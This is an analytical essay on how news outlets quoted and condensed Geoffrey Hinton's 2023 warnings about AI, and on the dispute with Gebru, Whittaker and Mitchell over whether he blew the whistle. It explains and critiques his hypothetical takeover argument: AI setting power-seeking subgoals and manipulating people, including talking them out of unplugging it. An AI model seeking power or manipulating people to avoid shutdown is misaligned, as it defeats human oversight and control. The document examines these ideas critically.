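| BBC article: some dangers are "quite scary" | Hinton, two words in the reporter's sentence | Not printed; the next quotation is that chatbots are not yet more intelligent than people but soon may be | He expected more benefits than risks in the shorter term and opposed stopping development |
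| Korn for CNN: he "had to 'blow the whistle'" | Hinton, except for "had to" | He wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" and say that people should worry about AI getting control | "Sort of", and that he had no solutions |
| CNN web clip: AI "could kill humans", perhaps unstoppably | Tapper for killing; CNN's paraphrase for the rest | AI could manipulate people and get around restrictions, and it is not clear that anyone can solve this | He spoke of control, and wanted a big effort to find a solution |
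| PBS NewsHour opening: countries can collaborate | Hinton | The field needs more money and scientists, and countries can cooperate as they did to avoid nuclear war | The nuclear precedent, and the call for more research |
| PBS opening (*Amanpour and Company*): humanity may be "just a passing phase" | Hinton, then Amanpour for "says it is" | It would be foolish to be optimistic or pessimistic; this outcome is possible | "We just don't know", before and after the line |
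| PBS page title (*Amanpour and Company*): "Existential Threat" | Hinton | The chance that AI becomes more intelligent than people and takes control | Every country has a reason to help prevent it |
| 60 Minutes clip: AI "might take over" if not "developed responsibly" | Hinton for the takeover, CBS for the condition | No path guarantees safety, and people cannot afford to get this wrong because AI might take over | "I'm not saying it will happen" |

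### How other outlets passed the quotations on

The phrase "quite scary" moved furthest from its original meaning. The BBC had applied it to some of the dangers of chatbots. The Christian Science Monitor was, if anything, more careful, and wrote of "some of the potential dangers" of the technology. McShane's (2023) *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton describes ‘nightmare scenario’ as he quits Google*, for the radio station LBC, also kept "some of". A picture caption in Business Post's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns of immediate danger as he resigns* dropped the "some" and had Hinton calling "the dangers of AI" quite scary. IBTimes UK's *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google and warns us all* said he found the chatbots themselves scary, ChatGPT in particular, which nothing he told the BBC supports.

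The Irish paper's phrase "immediate danger" is also doubtful. Its summary mentions misinformation, which was an immediate worry, but also chatbots exceeding human intelligence, and Hinton had told the BBC that they did not yet do so.

The phrase "nightmare scenario" also changed. The BBC had asked Hinton to say more about the "bad actors" in the *Times* article. He replied that this was "just a kind of worst-case scenario, kind of a nightmare scenario". His example started with a terrible decision by someone like Vladimir Putin to let robots create their own subgoals, the steps a system sets itself on the way to a goal. Such a system might eventually decide it needed more power.

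Taylor's headline in *Fortune* described a "nightmare scenario" where AI "begins to set itself objectives like gaining power". The article's first sentence described chatbots like ChatGPT beginning to seek power. Hinton's mention of Putin appears only later, in the full quotation, so someone who read just the headline and opening would think Hinton expected this to happen without anyone's help. Taylor also left out Hinton's view that development should not stop. LBC used "nightmare scenario" in its headline on the same day.

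Taylor's opening misreports what Hinton told the BBC, though it happens to be a fairly good guide to what he believed. Four days later, Hinton told Bennett that an AI might seek power in pursuit of "a perfectly reasonable goal", with no dictator involved. The Putin example was probably a narrower version of his worry, which he gave because the BBC had asked about bad actors.

The Independent ran an extract from the same BBC interview as a 48-second video with a grander title, *AI ‘godfather’ warns of ‘existential risk’ of robotic intelligence after quitting Google*. The quotation printed beneath the video is about the difference between biological and digital systems, and "existential risk" appears neither there nor in the BBC's article. Hinton may well have said it on camera, since he used similar phrases all week. "Robotic intelligence" is an odd description, though, because his argument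 to the BBC was about software that shares what it learns between many copies, which doesn't require robots.

Quotations from the CNN interview were somewhat more accurate. Smithsonian Magazine printed the whistle-blowing line with "sort of" intact. *AI threat like nuclear weapons, Hinton says* (BigDATAwire, 2023) accurately reported his reason for not signing the pause letter, but its headline changed the point of his comparison. Hinton had brought up nuclear weapons when Tapper asked about rules that governments and companies might agree on. He said that everyone loses a nuclear war and everyone would lose if AI took over, so China and the United States "should be able to get an agreement". The headline turned his reason for thinking that rivals could cooperate into a measure of how dangerous AI is. The page also cited Stanford's AI Index for the figure that more than a third of AI researchers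 believed artificial general intelligence could lead to a nuclear-level catastrophe, which must have strengthened that impression.

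## What he had time to explain in the May interviews

Headlines and clips shortened Hinton's statements, and he also had very different amounts of time in the interviews. PBS lists his conversation on *Amanpour and Company* at 17 minutes 54 seconds, about twice as long as his *PBS NewsHour* interview and roughly four times as long as his CNN interview. In the transcripts, he speaks about 400 words to Tapper on CNN, 1,000 to Bennett on *NewsHour* and more than 2,000 to Sreenivasan on *Amanpour and Company*.

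Hinton argued that AI might take control. Chatbots hold more knowledge than any person in far fewer connections than a human brain has, and identical copies of a chatbot can pool what they learn. He took both as signs that AI would soon be more intelligent than people. He also said that a system given almost any goal would find that more control helps it achieve that goal, and that a system much smarter than people could get that control by manipulating them.

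Hinton presented three of the four parts of his argument to Bennett but only two to Sreenivasan, whose interview was twice as long. He did not explain to Sreenivasan why a machine would seek power.

| | CNN, *The Lead* | PBS NewsHour | *Amanpour and Company* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | About 4 min (estimate) | 8 min 26 s | 17 min 54 s |
| Capacity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copying | No | No | Yes |
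| Subgoals (why a machine would want power) | No | Yes | No |
| Manipulation | Yes, but with no example | Yes, with the peas and cauliflower | No |
| View of a pause | Unworkable, because of China and the difficulty of checking | Not asked about the letter; stopping would be a mistake | Unrealistic, because AI is too useful |
| Spending on control | "A big effort" | "More or less equal" to spending on development | 50-50 |
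| Cooperation between rival states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Admitted he had no solution | Yes, twice | No | No, but said that control might be impossible |

Tapper asked seven questions in four minutes, and only the first was about how AI could do harm. The others covered solutions, earlier whistleblowers, a clip of Steve Wozniak, regulation, international rules and the technology companies. Hinton already had the rest of his argument ready. He had described copying and subgoals to the BBC the day before, and according to Brown's account, he went through all four parts of the argument at the EmTech conference the day after.

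### Capacity

When Bennett asked how human and machine intelligence compare, Hinton gave what he called "quite a long answer" in under a minute. A brain runs on about 30 watts and learns by changing the strengths of around 100 trillion connections. The AI systems of the time used something like a megawatt during training and had only about a trillion connections. Yet such a system could learn far more than any one person knows, which he said "suggests that it's a better learning algorithm than what the brain has got".

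He told Sreenivasan much the same and put the difference in basic common-sense knowledge at "thousands of times". (PBS's transcript has him giving the chatbot "100 as much storage capacity", but he must have said or meant a hundredth.)

Hinton's numbers are good enough for his purpose. "About a trillion" was an estimate, because the leading closed laboratories do not disclose how many weights their models have. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, notes that estimates based on prices and speeds can be wrong by a factor of two or more. That hardly matters when the gap is a hundredfold. A network can also store many facts in relatively few weights. Experiments in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a capacity of about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. The paper estimates that a model with seven billion weights could store more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.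 At the same capacity per weight, a model with a trillion weights could store about 140 times as much as the smaller model.

The inference from these numbers to a better learning algorithm is much weaker, because it ignores how much the model has read. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Developers typically train modern models on 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. If a chatbot knows thousands of times more than a person after reading thousands of times more, its learning algorithm could be no better than the brain's, or much worse. A brain also uses many of its connections for seeing, moving and other things that a text-only chatbot doesn't do.

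More recent evidence suggests that children learn words more efficiently than language models. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In this model, the odds that a child says a given word rise in proportion to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If κ is 1, each new exposure to a word counts as much as the last, and doubling the age doubles the odds. The children's κ averaged between 10.6 and 13.3 across the datasets. At the lowest of these averages, doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than 1,500.

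Frank also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a child has heard by the age of three. For the models, the equivalent of κ stayed close to 1. Unlike the children, they did not get better at learning from each word. The models were far smaller than the systems Hinton had in mind, and the study does not establish why the children improved. Still, the result casts some doubt on the claim that the networks have the better algorithm.

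None of the interviewers in May raised this objection, but Hinton answered it on 7 October at a panel that CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT, later put online. He said people had been unfairly comparing an MIT undergraduate with a network that knows nothing. If a trained language model and the undergraduate both face a new task, he said, there is "not nearly so much difference in statistical efficiency", meaning how much each learns from a given amount of data. On this view, people learn quickly because they already know so much, and a machine can have extensive background knowledge too.

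This is a fair reply about learning a new task, but it doesn't show that the model acquired its background knowledge efficiently. Frank notes that models usually need far more data than a child receives before they can learn from a few examples. Evolution gave children a head start, which could support Hinton's case, but nobody knows how much to allow for it. The evidence better supports Hinton's narrower claim at the same panel that these systems can "pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights".

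### Copying

Hinton gave Sreenivasan his fullest account of copying models. A company can run one model on 10,000 computers, all with the same connection strengths, or weights. Each copy learns from different data, and the copies then use their weights to share what they have learned. He said they could exchange trillions of bits a second, compared with hundreds for people using sentences. Taken literally, those figures make the copies' exchange about ten billion times faster.

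He described the sharing as "just" copying the weights, which leaves out a step. If one copy took over another's weights, it would lose what it had learned itself, so the copies combine their changes. If a weight is 0.50 in two copies, for example, one copy's data might raise it by 0.02 and the other's by 0.04. The software averages the two changes and sets the weight to 0.53 in both, so each copy now reflects data it never processed. Brains can't do this, because no two are wired alike and a connection strength from one would mean nothing in another.

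He explained this more simply to other audiences. He told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people all automatically knew whatever one of them learned. Brown reports that at EmTech, Hinton contrasted this with the "long, painful process" of teaching someone quantum mechanics.

This is the best supported of his four arguments, since it describes how engineers already trained large networks. But the sharing took place during training. The copies of ChatGPT that the public used in 2023 did not change their weights after each conversation. A fact that one user typed in therefore did not instantly reach all the other copies, though the BBC's readers could easily have thought it did.

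Copying also weakens the argument from capacity. Hinton told Sreenivasan that copying is why ChatGPT can learn thousands of times more than a person. If so, the chatbot's huge knowledge comes largely from many copies reading different things at once, and is weak evidence of how well any one copy learns. Sreenivasan's viewers heard enough to notice this, but Bennett's heard about capacity as evidence of a better algorithm and nothing about the copies.

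Hinton and Sreenivasan spent much of the remaining time on *Amanpour and Company* discussing whether chatbots understand anything. Hinton said Google's PaLM model had shocked him slightly by explaining why his jokes were funny, an ability he had long used as a test of understanding. When Sreenivasan said chatbots are commonly described as autocomplete, Hinton replied that really good autocomplete requires understanding what someone is saying.

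He also asked viewers to suppose that all cats had to be one sex and all dogs the other. He said most people find it more natural to make the cats female, and decide this without reasoning, because the pattern of brain activity for "cat" is more like the one for "woman". He thought chatbots worked in a similar way, by intuition. These examples help to explain why he took chatbots seriously as minds, though they don't bear on whether a chatbot would try to take over. A four-minute interview would have been too short for them.

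### Subgoals

Bennett got the missing step because he followed up. He first asked what smarter-than-human AI would do. Hinton said the question was what would motivate it, but went straight on to how easily it could manipulate people. Bennett then asked why an AI would want to do that, and whether it would need some form of sentience. Hinton told him not to get confused by sentience and explained motivation instead. Sreenivasan had raised consciousness too, but when discussing how chatbots make decisions, and Hinton answered him by arguing that they really do think.

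Hinton described what could happen if people give an AI a goal and let it set subgoals, as someone who wants to get to the airport makes it a subgoal to find a taxi. A capable system would soon notice that getting more control makes all its other goals easier to achieve. So a system with a harmless goal might decide to gain a lot more power to reach it, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. The machine doesn't need to be conscious, hate anyone, or care about power for its own sake.

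Someone does have to build the ability to set subgoals into an AI, and Hinton's accounts of this differed slightly. On *NewsHour* he treated it as an ordinary part of giving an AI a task. At EmTech his "big worry" was that someone would add it "sooner or later", though Brown reports that he also noted some versions of ChatGPT could already do it.

The argument shows that power would be useful to a system with almost any goal, but not that a particular system would seek it. A traveller who needs a taxi has no reason to take over the taxi company, because that would be slow and risky and one taxi is enough. An AI with a modest goal might reason the same way, and developers can try to train it not to seek power. The danger is greater for open-ended goals, where more resources always help, and for systems capable enough to gain power with little effort or risk. Hinton allowed for some of this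 by saying only that an AI "might" behave this way. His airport example makes the idea of a subgoal clear, but viewers had to accept the step from finding a taxi to seeking power largely without explanation.

An NPR report later that month, carried by the Colorado public radio station KUNC (2023), shows how easily people could misunderstand Hinton without this step. In a clip, he said that things smarter than people "might get bad motives and take control". The reporter, Bobby Allyn, said Hinton meant something more like disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections, not robots invading the White House. But on *NewsHour*, Hinton had listed fake news as a separate risk that many other people were already discussing, and said he wanted to talk about AI taking control. His phrase "bad motives" also summarized his own argument poorly, because in that argument the original goal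 can be harmless.

### Manipulation

Hinton gave Bennett's viewers his clearest example of how a machine without a body could control people. He asked them to imagine offering a two-year-old a choice between peas and cauliflower. The child picks one without realising it could refuse both. A system much smarter than people might steer them in the same way, by deciding which options they consider, and they would feel that they had chosen freely.

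He then said that people can "invade a building in Washington" without going there, by manipulating others. He was presumably thinking of the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, though he didn't name it. He said an AI could be much better at this than any politician, because its training would include every novel and the works of Machiavelli.

A parent controls a two-year-old partly through intelligence, but also by buying the food, cooking it and deciding when dinner is over. An AI would start without those practical powers and would have to persuade people to hand them over. The Washington example fits the argument better because a speaker there got other people to act for him, although many were already inclined to.

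On CNN, Hinton gave no example of manipulation, and Tapper did not ask why an AI would want to manipulate anyone. Viewers heard that a smart machine could get its way but were given no reason to think it would have aims of its own, so a sceptic could reasonably have dismissed the claim as science fiction. Bennett's viewers had much better grounds for taking the claim seriously or disagreeing with it.

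### Why he did not sign the pause letter

Hinton brought up the letter himself on CNN, after Tapper asked about pulling the plug. He said he hadn't signed because people in China would carry on if Americans stopped, and because it is "very hard to verify" whether anyone is still working on AI. When Sreenivasan asked him directly, he called the idea "completely unrealistic" but did not mention China. He said AI would be so useful for medical scans, solar cells and flood prediction that people were bound to develop it. He conceded that the letter was "maybe a sensible way of getting media attention". Brown reports that at EmTech he also cited competition between companies as an obstacle, and said that stopping might be rational but it was naive to expect it.

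He also thought developing AI was worthwhile, as he had told the BBC. In a tweet that Daniel quotes, posted on the day of the *NewsHour* interview, he said there was "so much possible benefit" that work should continue, with "comparable resources" put into making AI safe.

Most of this is an argument against stopping AI research, which the letter did not propose, although Hinton described the letter on CNN as "the petition saying we should stop working on A.I." Doctors could have kept developing tools to read scans during the pause. His points about China and verification are more relevant, because the signatories wanted every laboratory to take part and outsiders to be able to verify the pause.

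His position is also hard to reconcile with his remark to the *Times* that companies should not scale up further until they understood whether they could control the result. That remark is stricter than the letter in one respect, because it sets no time limit. He may have been describing what companies ought to do while doubting that a petition could make them do it, which would be consistent. But neither Tapper nor Sreenivasan asked him about the remark, and viewers who had read the *Times* could fairly have wondered why he hadn't signed.

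### What he asked for instead

Besides more scientists, he mainly asked for more money to be spent on controlling AI. He told Bennett that the world should put "more or less equal resources" into making AI more powerful and into keeping it under control. He told Sreenivasan that about 99 per cent of the money was going into development and 1 per cent into work on the dangers, and that the split should be more like 50-50. He gave no source for the 99 per cent, which was plainly a figure of speech.

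He expected most of the useful work to happen inside the companies. He told Sreenivasan that people who build a system can run many small experiments on it before it gets out of control, while philosophers can only speculate. He compared this to programming, where people who try something out soon find that they did not understand it as well as they thought.

This is sensible as far as the research goes, but it leaves competing companies to decide how much to spend on slowing themselves down. Nobody asked Hinton how to get from 1 per cent to 50. According to the NPR report on KUNC, he wanted politicians to put equal time and money into guardrails, which would at least give the job to someone other than the companies. He has since been blunter about the incentives, telling Fortune (2026) that a person with stock options would "just build a huge computer and get on with it".

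His most specific proposal in May was about fake videos, and he had nothing comparable to propose for superintelligence. He suggested to Sreenivasan that governments should treat fake videos like counterfeit money and imprison people for ten years if they make a video with AI and don't label it. Knowingly passing on a fake should presumably be a crime too, as it is with banknotes. He had discussed the idea with Senator Bernie Sanders, who liked it. He said the drawback was that some politicians "would like to lose democracy" and would not want such a law.

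He thought superintelligence was the easier subject for international agreement. Countries might use fake videos or military robots against each other, but none would want AI to take over from people. He made his comparison with nuclear war in all three interviews. He also told Bennett that this hope of cooperation was one reason he added his own warning to those about present harms.

The comparison leaves out a difficulty Hinton had raised himself. He told Tapper that China would not stop and that checking was very hard, and about two minutes later that China and the United States should be able to reach an agreement. Both can be true if the agreement is to share research on control, without halting development. Any agreement to limit dangerous systems would need the checking he had just called very hard, and training runs are harder to count than missiles. Two countries can also both fear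 a takeover by AI and keep racing, because each thinks the danger is further off than Hinton does or trusts itself to handle it. Agreement also seems difficult because, as he told Bennett, many of the organisations developing AI were defence departments, some of which would like to build systems that kill "people of a particular kind".

Hinton was open about having little to offer on the central problem. He told Tapper twice in four minutes that he had no solution. Daniel quotes him going further at EmTech: "I'm not sure there is a solution." When Bennett asked whether there would be any coming back once AI was more intelligent than people, Hinton said he didn't know. He added that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't taken it in because the aliens spoke good English. By August 2025 he had ruled out one approach, telling a conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep people dominant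 over submissive AI systems was "not going to work", according to Egan in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*.

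## The dispute over calling him a whistleblower

According to CNN's transcript, Tapper's third question to Hinton was about whistleblowers who had been warning about AI for years. He named Timnit Gebru, who he said "was forced out of Google for voicing his concerns", and asked whether Hinton wished he had stood behind the whistleblowers more. Hinton pointed out that Gebru is a woman. He then said that the whistleblowers had "rather different concerns from mine", that it is easier to speak up after leaving a company, and that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

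Hinton never said whether he wished he had supported them, and Tapper went on to a clip of Steve Wozniak. Critics were still quoting the answer in August. Tapper had also introduced the word "whistleblowers". Two questions later, Hinton said he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle", and he may have picked up the phrase from Tapper.

### How Gebru left Google

Gebru is a computer scientist who led Google's small ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they and other researchers wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models. They warned that a model trained on huge amounts of web text picks up the prejudices in it, and that a bigger collection of text is not necessarily more representative. They also objected to the environmental impact of ever-larger models.

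Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. The Guardian (2023) reports that she offered to remove the names if the company specified its objections, and said she would otherwise resign. She also emailed women in Google's AI division, accusing the company of "silencing marginalised voices". That December, while she was on holiday, a colleague texted to ask whether she had really left. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

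They also disagree about the paper. According to Wired, Jeff Dean, who later wrote Hinton's warm farewell, told staff that it was subpar and that its authors had not followed the approval process. Gebru says it had gone through the usual process. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) reports that Dean apologised in 2021 for how Google had handled her exit. Tapper's "forced out" seems fair, since even by Google's account she left over a dispute about her research.

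### Whether he blew the whistle

A whistleblower usually reveals wrongdoing that an organisation has kept hidden. Mohammad Hosseini, a researcher at Northwestern University, wrote in West Hawaii Today that Hinton's warning "looks nothing like whistle-blowing". He wrote that if Hinton meant the warning, he should tell the public what was happening "behind Google's doors".

The transcripts support Hosseini. Hinton revealed no misconduct at Google in any of the three American interviews, and he praised the company in one. The closest he came to sharing inside information was saying that PaLM could explain his jokes. Tapper asked whether technology companies had too much money and power at stake to be part of the solution. Hinton replied that they were the most likely to work out how to control AI, whereas whistleblowers more often want outsiders to step in.

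Hosseini's contrast with Gebru is weaker. He presents her as having revealed what was going on inside Google, but her paper was a survey of research and disclosed no company secret. She exposed Google's treatment of the paper. Meredith Whittaker, another former Google researcher, perhaps came closer to the usual meaning of whistleblower. While still at Google, she organised colleagues against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software to analyse images from military drones.

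Hosseini also called Hinton's claim vague and noted that Gebru and her co-authors had made specific recommendations, such as documenting training data and weighing a model's costs before building it. That is a fair criticism of the CNN interview he was quoting. Three days later, on *NewsHour*, Hinton explained why a machine might seek power, but he still had nothing as practical to recommend.

Hinton was warning about a whole technology, and he did not need to reveal secrets to do so. "Whistleblower" is therefore the wrong word for him, although he had qualified it with "sort of".

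### His silence in 2020

The complaint that he had failed his colleagues is more serious. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, an interview from the same week, Whittaker called his media appearances an "autumn-years redemption tour". She had not seen him at any of the employees' rallies, she said, or heard from him when Google hired a union-busting firm. (Whittaker says Google forced her out in 2019, while the company says she chose to go.)

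Whittaker argued that people will only raise concerns if it is safe to do so, and that senior colleagues who keep quiet while a company retaliates are "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people". She responded to Hinton's remark that leaving first makes it easier to raise concerns by saying, "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong." She thought staying was more effective because employees who act together can refuse to do the work.

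Mitchell, whom Google fired a few months after Gebru left, made much the same complaint. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that she told the Associated Press she was upset Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a powerful position at the company. Gebru told Rolling Stone India that Hinton was nowhere to be seen when she lost her job.

Hinton replied in a statement to the magazine. He said he had not interacted with Gebru at Google, and had decided not to comment publicly because colleagues he knew well and trusted had conflicting views of what happened. This is a better explanation than the one he gave Tapper, since a person can defend a colleague's freedom to publish without sharing her concerns.

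It is still only a partial defence. Someone unsure whether Google had fired Gebru could have spoken up for independent research without taking a side on that, as many people did. Kahn (2020) reported that by 4 December 2020 more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of whom worked at Google, had signed a letter that expressed solidarity with her and called on the company to strengthen its commitment to research integrity.

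Hinton could probably have signed at less risk than most of those 600, since by his own account Google valued him enough to ask him to stay in 2023. He may already have felt the loyalty to a paying employer that he later described to Sreenivasan. That loyalty is respectable, but if everyone at Google had felt it, only outsiders would have raised the alarm.

Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion thought Hinton had also waited too long to give his own warning. In *Warnings from AI's 'godfather' should have come sooner*, she recalled a 2015 *New Yorker* article in which he discussed how politicians might use AI to terrorise people. When asked why he continued the research, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

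This criticism holds for the misuse of AI, which had evidently worried him for years, but not for a takeover by AI, at least if he is right about when he changed his mind. He told Sreenivasan that he had become convinced only "a couple months ago" that digital systems were learning better than brains do, so he could hardly have warned of a takeover in 2020.

Olson made a better point about Google. She credited the company with holding back its language model LaMDA for two years while it worked on safety and bias, but said that its record of stifling internal concerns made Hinton's claim that it had acted "very responsibly" only partly true. None of the interviewers raised this with him. Tapper asked about Hinton's conduct towards Gebru but not Google's, and Sreenivasan did not challenge Hinton's praise of the company.

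Olson hoped that Hinton's departure would encourage others to speak up, and there was some sign that it might. Catherine Olsson, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, tweeted that she often thought about when she would quit, and that "I can already tell this move will influence me."

### Whom the programmes listened to

Whittaker also objected to the attention Hinton was getting. She said that the people who had raised the earliest and best-grounded concerns about AI were mostly women, particularly Black women and other women of colour. She summed up the reaction to Hinton as "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true". In *Google’s ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, Thalen quotes her tweet that women "rang the AI alarm years ago" and suffered for it.

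About two months before Hinton left Google, Gebru appeared in a *60 Minutes* report on chatbots. In the script, CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, she says that AI companies should have to test their products and disclose the side effects, as drug makers do. A companion web article, CBS News' *ChatGPT and large language model bias*, was almost entirely about her views and mentioned how she left Google. But on air she gave only one answer, of fewer than 90 words, and most of the report went to the president of Microsoft. The same programme gave Hinton 13 minutes that October.

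An earlier *60 Minutes* report gives Whittaker stronger support. In May 2021 the programme covered police use of facial recognition without interviewing Joy Buolamwini. She and Gebru had found that commercial systems misclassified the faces of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, against 0.8 per cent for white men. Buolamwini said she had spent eight to ten hours helping the producers and had built them a demonstration, according to The Lily's *60 Minutes ran an episode about algorithm bias*. About 6,000 people signed a petition in protest.

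CBS News responded with *An editor's note on our report, "Facial Recognition"* (2021). It called Buolamwini "an important part of the research" and explained that the police and two men who said they had been wrongly arrested had taken up all the available time. That may well be true, but the producers used her expertise without telling viewers her name.

Data on news coverage complicate the charge. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Expert, or Industry Experts?* (2019) counted how often news outlets in Britain and the United States mentioned a sample of AI scholars. Women made up only 6 per cent of the sample and received 6.7 per cent of the mentions, slightly more than their share. Scholars with ties to industry made up 16 per cent of the sample and received 64.8 per cent of the mentions. That imbalance fits Whittaker's wider complaint about corporate power, and Hinton belonged to the favoured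 group until May 2023.

Programmes also had a good journalistic reason to interview Hinton, since he had spent decades building neural networks and had changed his mind about them. That doesn't explain why no programme invited Gebru to reply after Tapper raised her case and Hinton ranked her concerns below his own.

### Whether talk of a takeover is a distraction

One Twitter user whom Thalen quotes thought Hinton was raising "the very same" concerns that had cost Gebru her job. Their concerns overlapped on misinformation, but Hinton was right that his main fear was different. Years earlier, after counting six people of colour among 8,500 delegates at an AI conference, Gebru had written on Facebook that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about groupthink and arrogance among the people building them.

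In The Guardian on 22 May, she responded to the takeover debate without naming Hinton. She said such talk "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool", which lets the builders blame a powerful machine for what they chose to make for profit. She called this "extremely distracting" from harms that people were already suffering.

Hinton only partly blamed the technology. When Bennett asked whether the problem was the technology or the people behind it, he said it was the combination. He told Sreenivasan that if AI widens the gap between rich and poor, the blame lies with "how we organize society", not AI. But in his account of a takeover, the AI itself does the harm, and he said little about the executives who would have decided to build it.

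Whittaker said she heard Hinton's phrase "existentially serious" as "Those aren't existential to me", coming from a rich man with investments in AI companies whom discrimination would never touch. They disagreed partly about what "existential" means. Hinton used it for AI taking control from people, which excludes discrimination however many lives it damages, while Whittaker meant a threat to the lives of the people it affects. Hinton's wealth may explain what he worries about, but it doesn't affect whether he is right.

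The disagreement was also about which AI risks are more serious. When Rolling Stone India asked whether he stood by his answer, Hinton said that being replaced by a more intelligent machine was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He added that those problems were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

Whittaker also said that there was no evidence of consciousness in these models and that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton's argument doesn't depend on consciousness, as he told Bennett. Unplugging is a better objection, and his claim about manipulation was meant to answer it, since a system good enough at persuasion might talk people out of unplugging it.

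Bennett was the only interviewer who raised the objection that warnings about existential risk distract from AI's present risks. "I don't want to distract from those," Hinton replied, according to Bennett and Cuevas. He called the present risks very important and said, "I just want to add this other existential threat". Two days earlier, Mitchell had said that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography made without women's consent. The transcripts partly support her. Hinton discussed job losses and fake news on *NewsHour*, and at greater length on *Amanpour and Company*, but he gave bias and discrimination only half a sentence on *NewsHour* and didn't mention them in the other two interviews.

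In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings like Hinton's make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, who saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms, which remained their greater concern.

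This is good evidence against the idea that Hinton's interviews made viewers forget about discrimination, though reading headlines in an experiment is not much like watching a famous scientist on television. The existential risks he discussed did not dominate the news in general either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that 6.7 per cent of the North American coverage of AI risks it analysed concerned existential risks, compared with 50.9 per cent for risks to society.

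Critics can still argue that the distraction happens among politicians and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave this open. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues examined the supposed steps in the distraction, including the claim that talk of doom attracts investment to AI companies. They found no evidence for that claim and thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation for the investment. Uuk is not neutral, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but the reasoning is sound. It shows that the objection is unproven, though it does not refute it.

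### Dissent in the May coverage

None of the broadcasters' May interviews or accompanying articles included a researcher who disagreed with Hinton. The BBC's article quoted Matt Clifford, the chairman of a British research agency, who wanted the world to invest "heavily and urgently in AI safety and control". Tapper played a clip of Wozniak talking about people using AI for "really evil purposes", and Hinton agreed with him. PBS's transcript of *Amanpour and Company* includes no other expert.

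The Associated Press's coverage on 3 May was better. O'Brien reported on Hinton's talk at the EmTech conference and included the views of Mitchell, Bengio and Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere. Gomez complained of "extraordinary leaps of imagination" and said that talk of extinction harmed practical efforts at regulation. O'Brien disclosed that Hinton had invested in Cohere. Bengio was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but more optimistic. He thought the short-term and long-term dangers were both very serious, and had warned for years about biased data, one of the short-term dangers.

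| Coverage | Other voices | Objection included | Hinton's reply to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC article | Clifford, Bengio, Dean | None | None needed |
| CNN | Wozniak, in a clip | Tapper's question about Gebru | Her concerns were different and less "existentially serious" |
| *PBS NewsHour* | Brooks and Capehart, later in the programme | Distraction, which Bennett attributed to "other experts" | He wanted to add a risk |
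| *Amanpour and Company* | None | None | None needed |
| Associated Press | Mitchell, Gomez, Bengio | His silence at Google, distraction and exaggeration | None printed |

A reporter writing an article can call three more people, which is harder during a four-minute live interview. Bennett still raised the distraction objection in one question, and his viewers heard Hinton's answer, which the Associated Press report did not include. But Bennett didn't name any of the "other experts", so viewers could not tell that some of them had worked at Google and lost their jobs there.

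The Associated Press report contained little criticism of Hinton's argument itself. Mitchell objected to his priorities. Gomez ridiculed the idea of chatbots getting hold of nuclear weapons, but Hinton had compared a takeover to nuclear war without suggesting that AI would start one. O'Brien wrote that researchers were less likely to agree on how language models prone to making things up would become smarter than people, but he quoted nobody explaining why the models might not.

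## From daily news in May to 60 Minutes in October

Five weeks before the *Times* story, while he still worked for Google, Hinton acknowledged on American television that AI might wipe out humanity. CBS recorded the interview on 1 March 2023 at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, according to the network's description, which the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted. It aired on 25 March and drew much less attention than his interviews in May.

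### The March interview

CBS titled the interview *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" talks impact and potential of new AI* on its website and described it as a conversation about "the past, present and future of AI", rather than presenting it as a warning.

Nearly 28 minutes into the recording, the interviewer, Brook Silva-Braga, told Hinton he could laugh off the next question, then asked for the chances of "AI just wiping out humanity". *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, a forum post that transcribes the exchange, reports that Hinton laughed and put the chances "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent". He then said it was "not inconceivable. That's all I'll say."

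Hinton also thought that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it didn't wipe anyone out, but he worried about a political system "where it needs everybody to be sensible". Just before this, he had said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous lethal weapons "right away" if he had them. So in March he seems to have worried more about what people would do with AI than about AI taking control, and the post's writer read him the same way.

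The writer had seen several people sharing news articles that quoted "not inconceivable", often without the rest of the answer. This coverage doesn't seem to have led to a round of television interviews.

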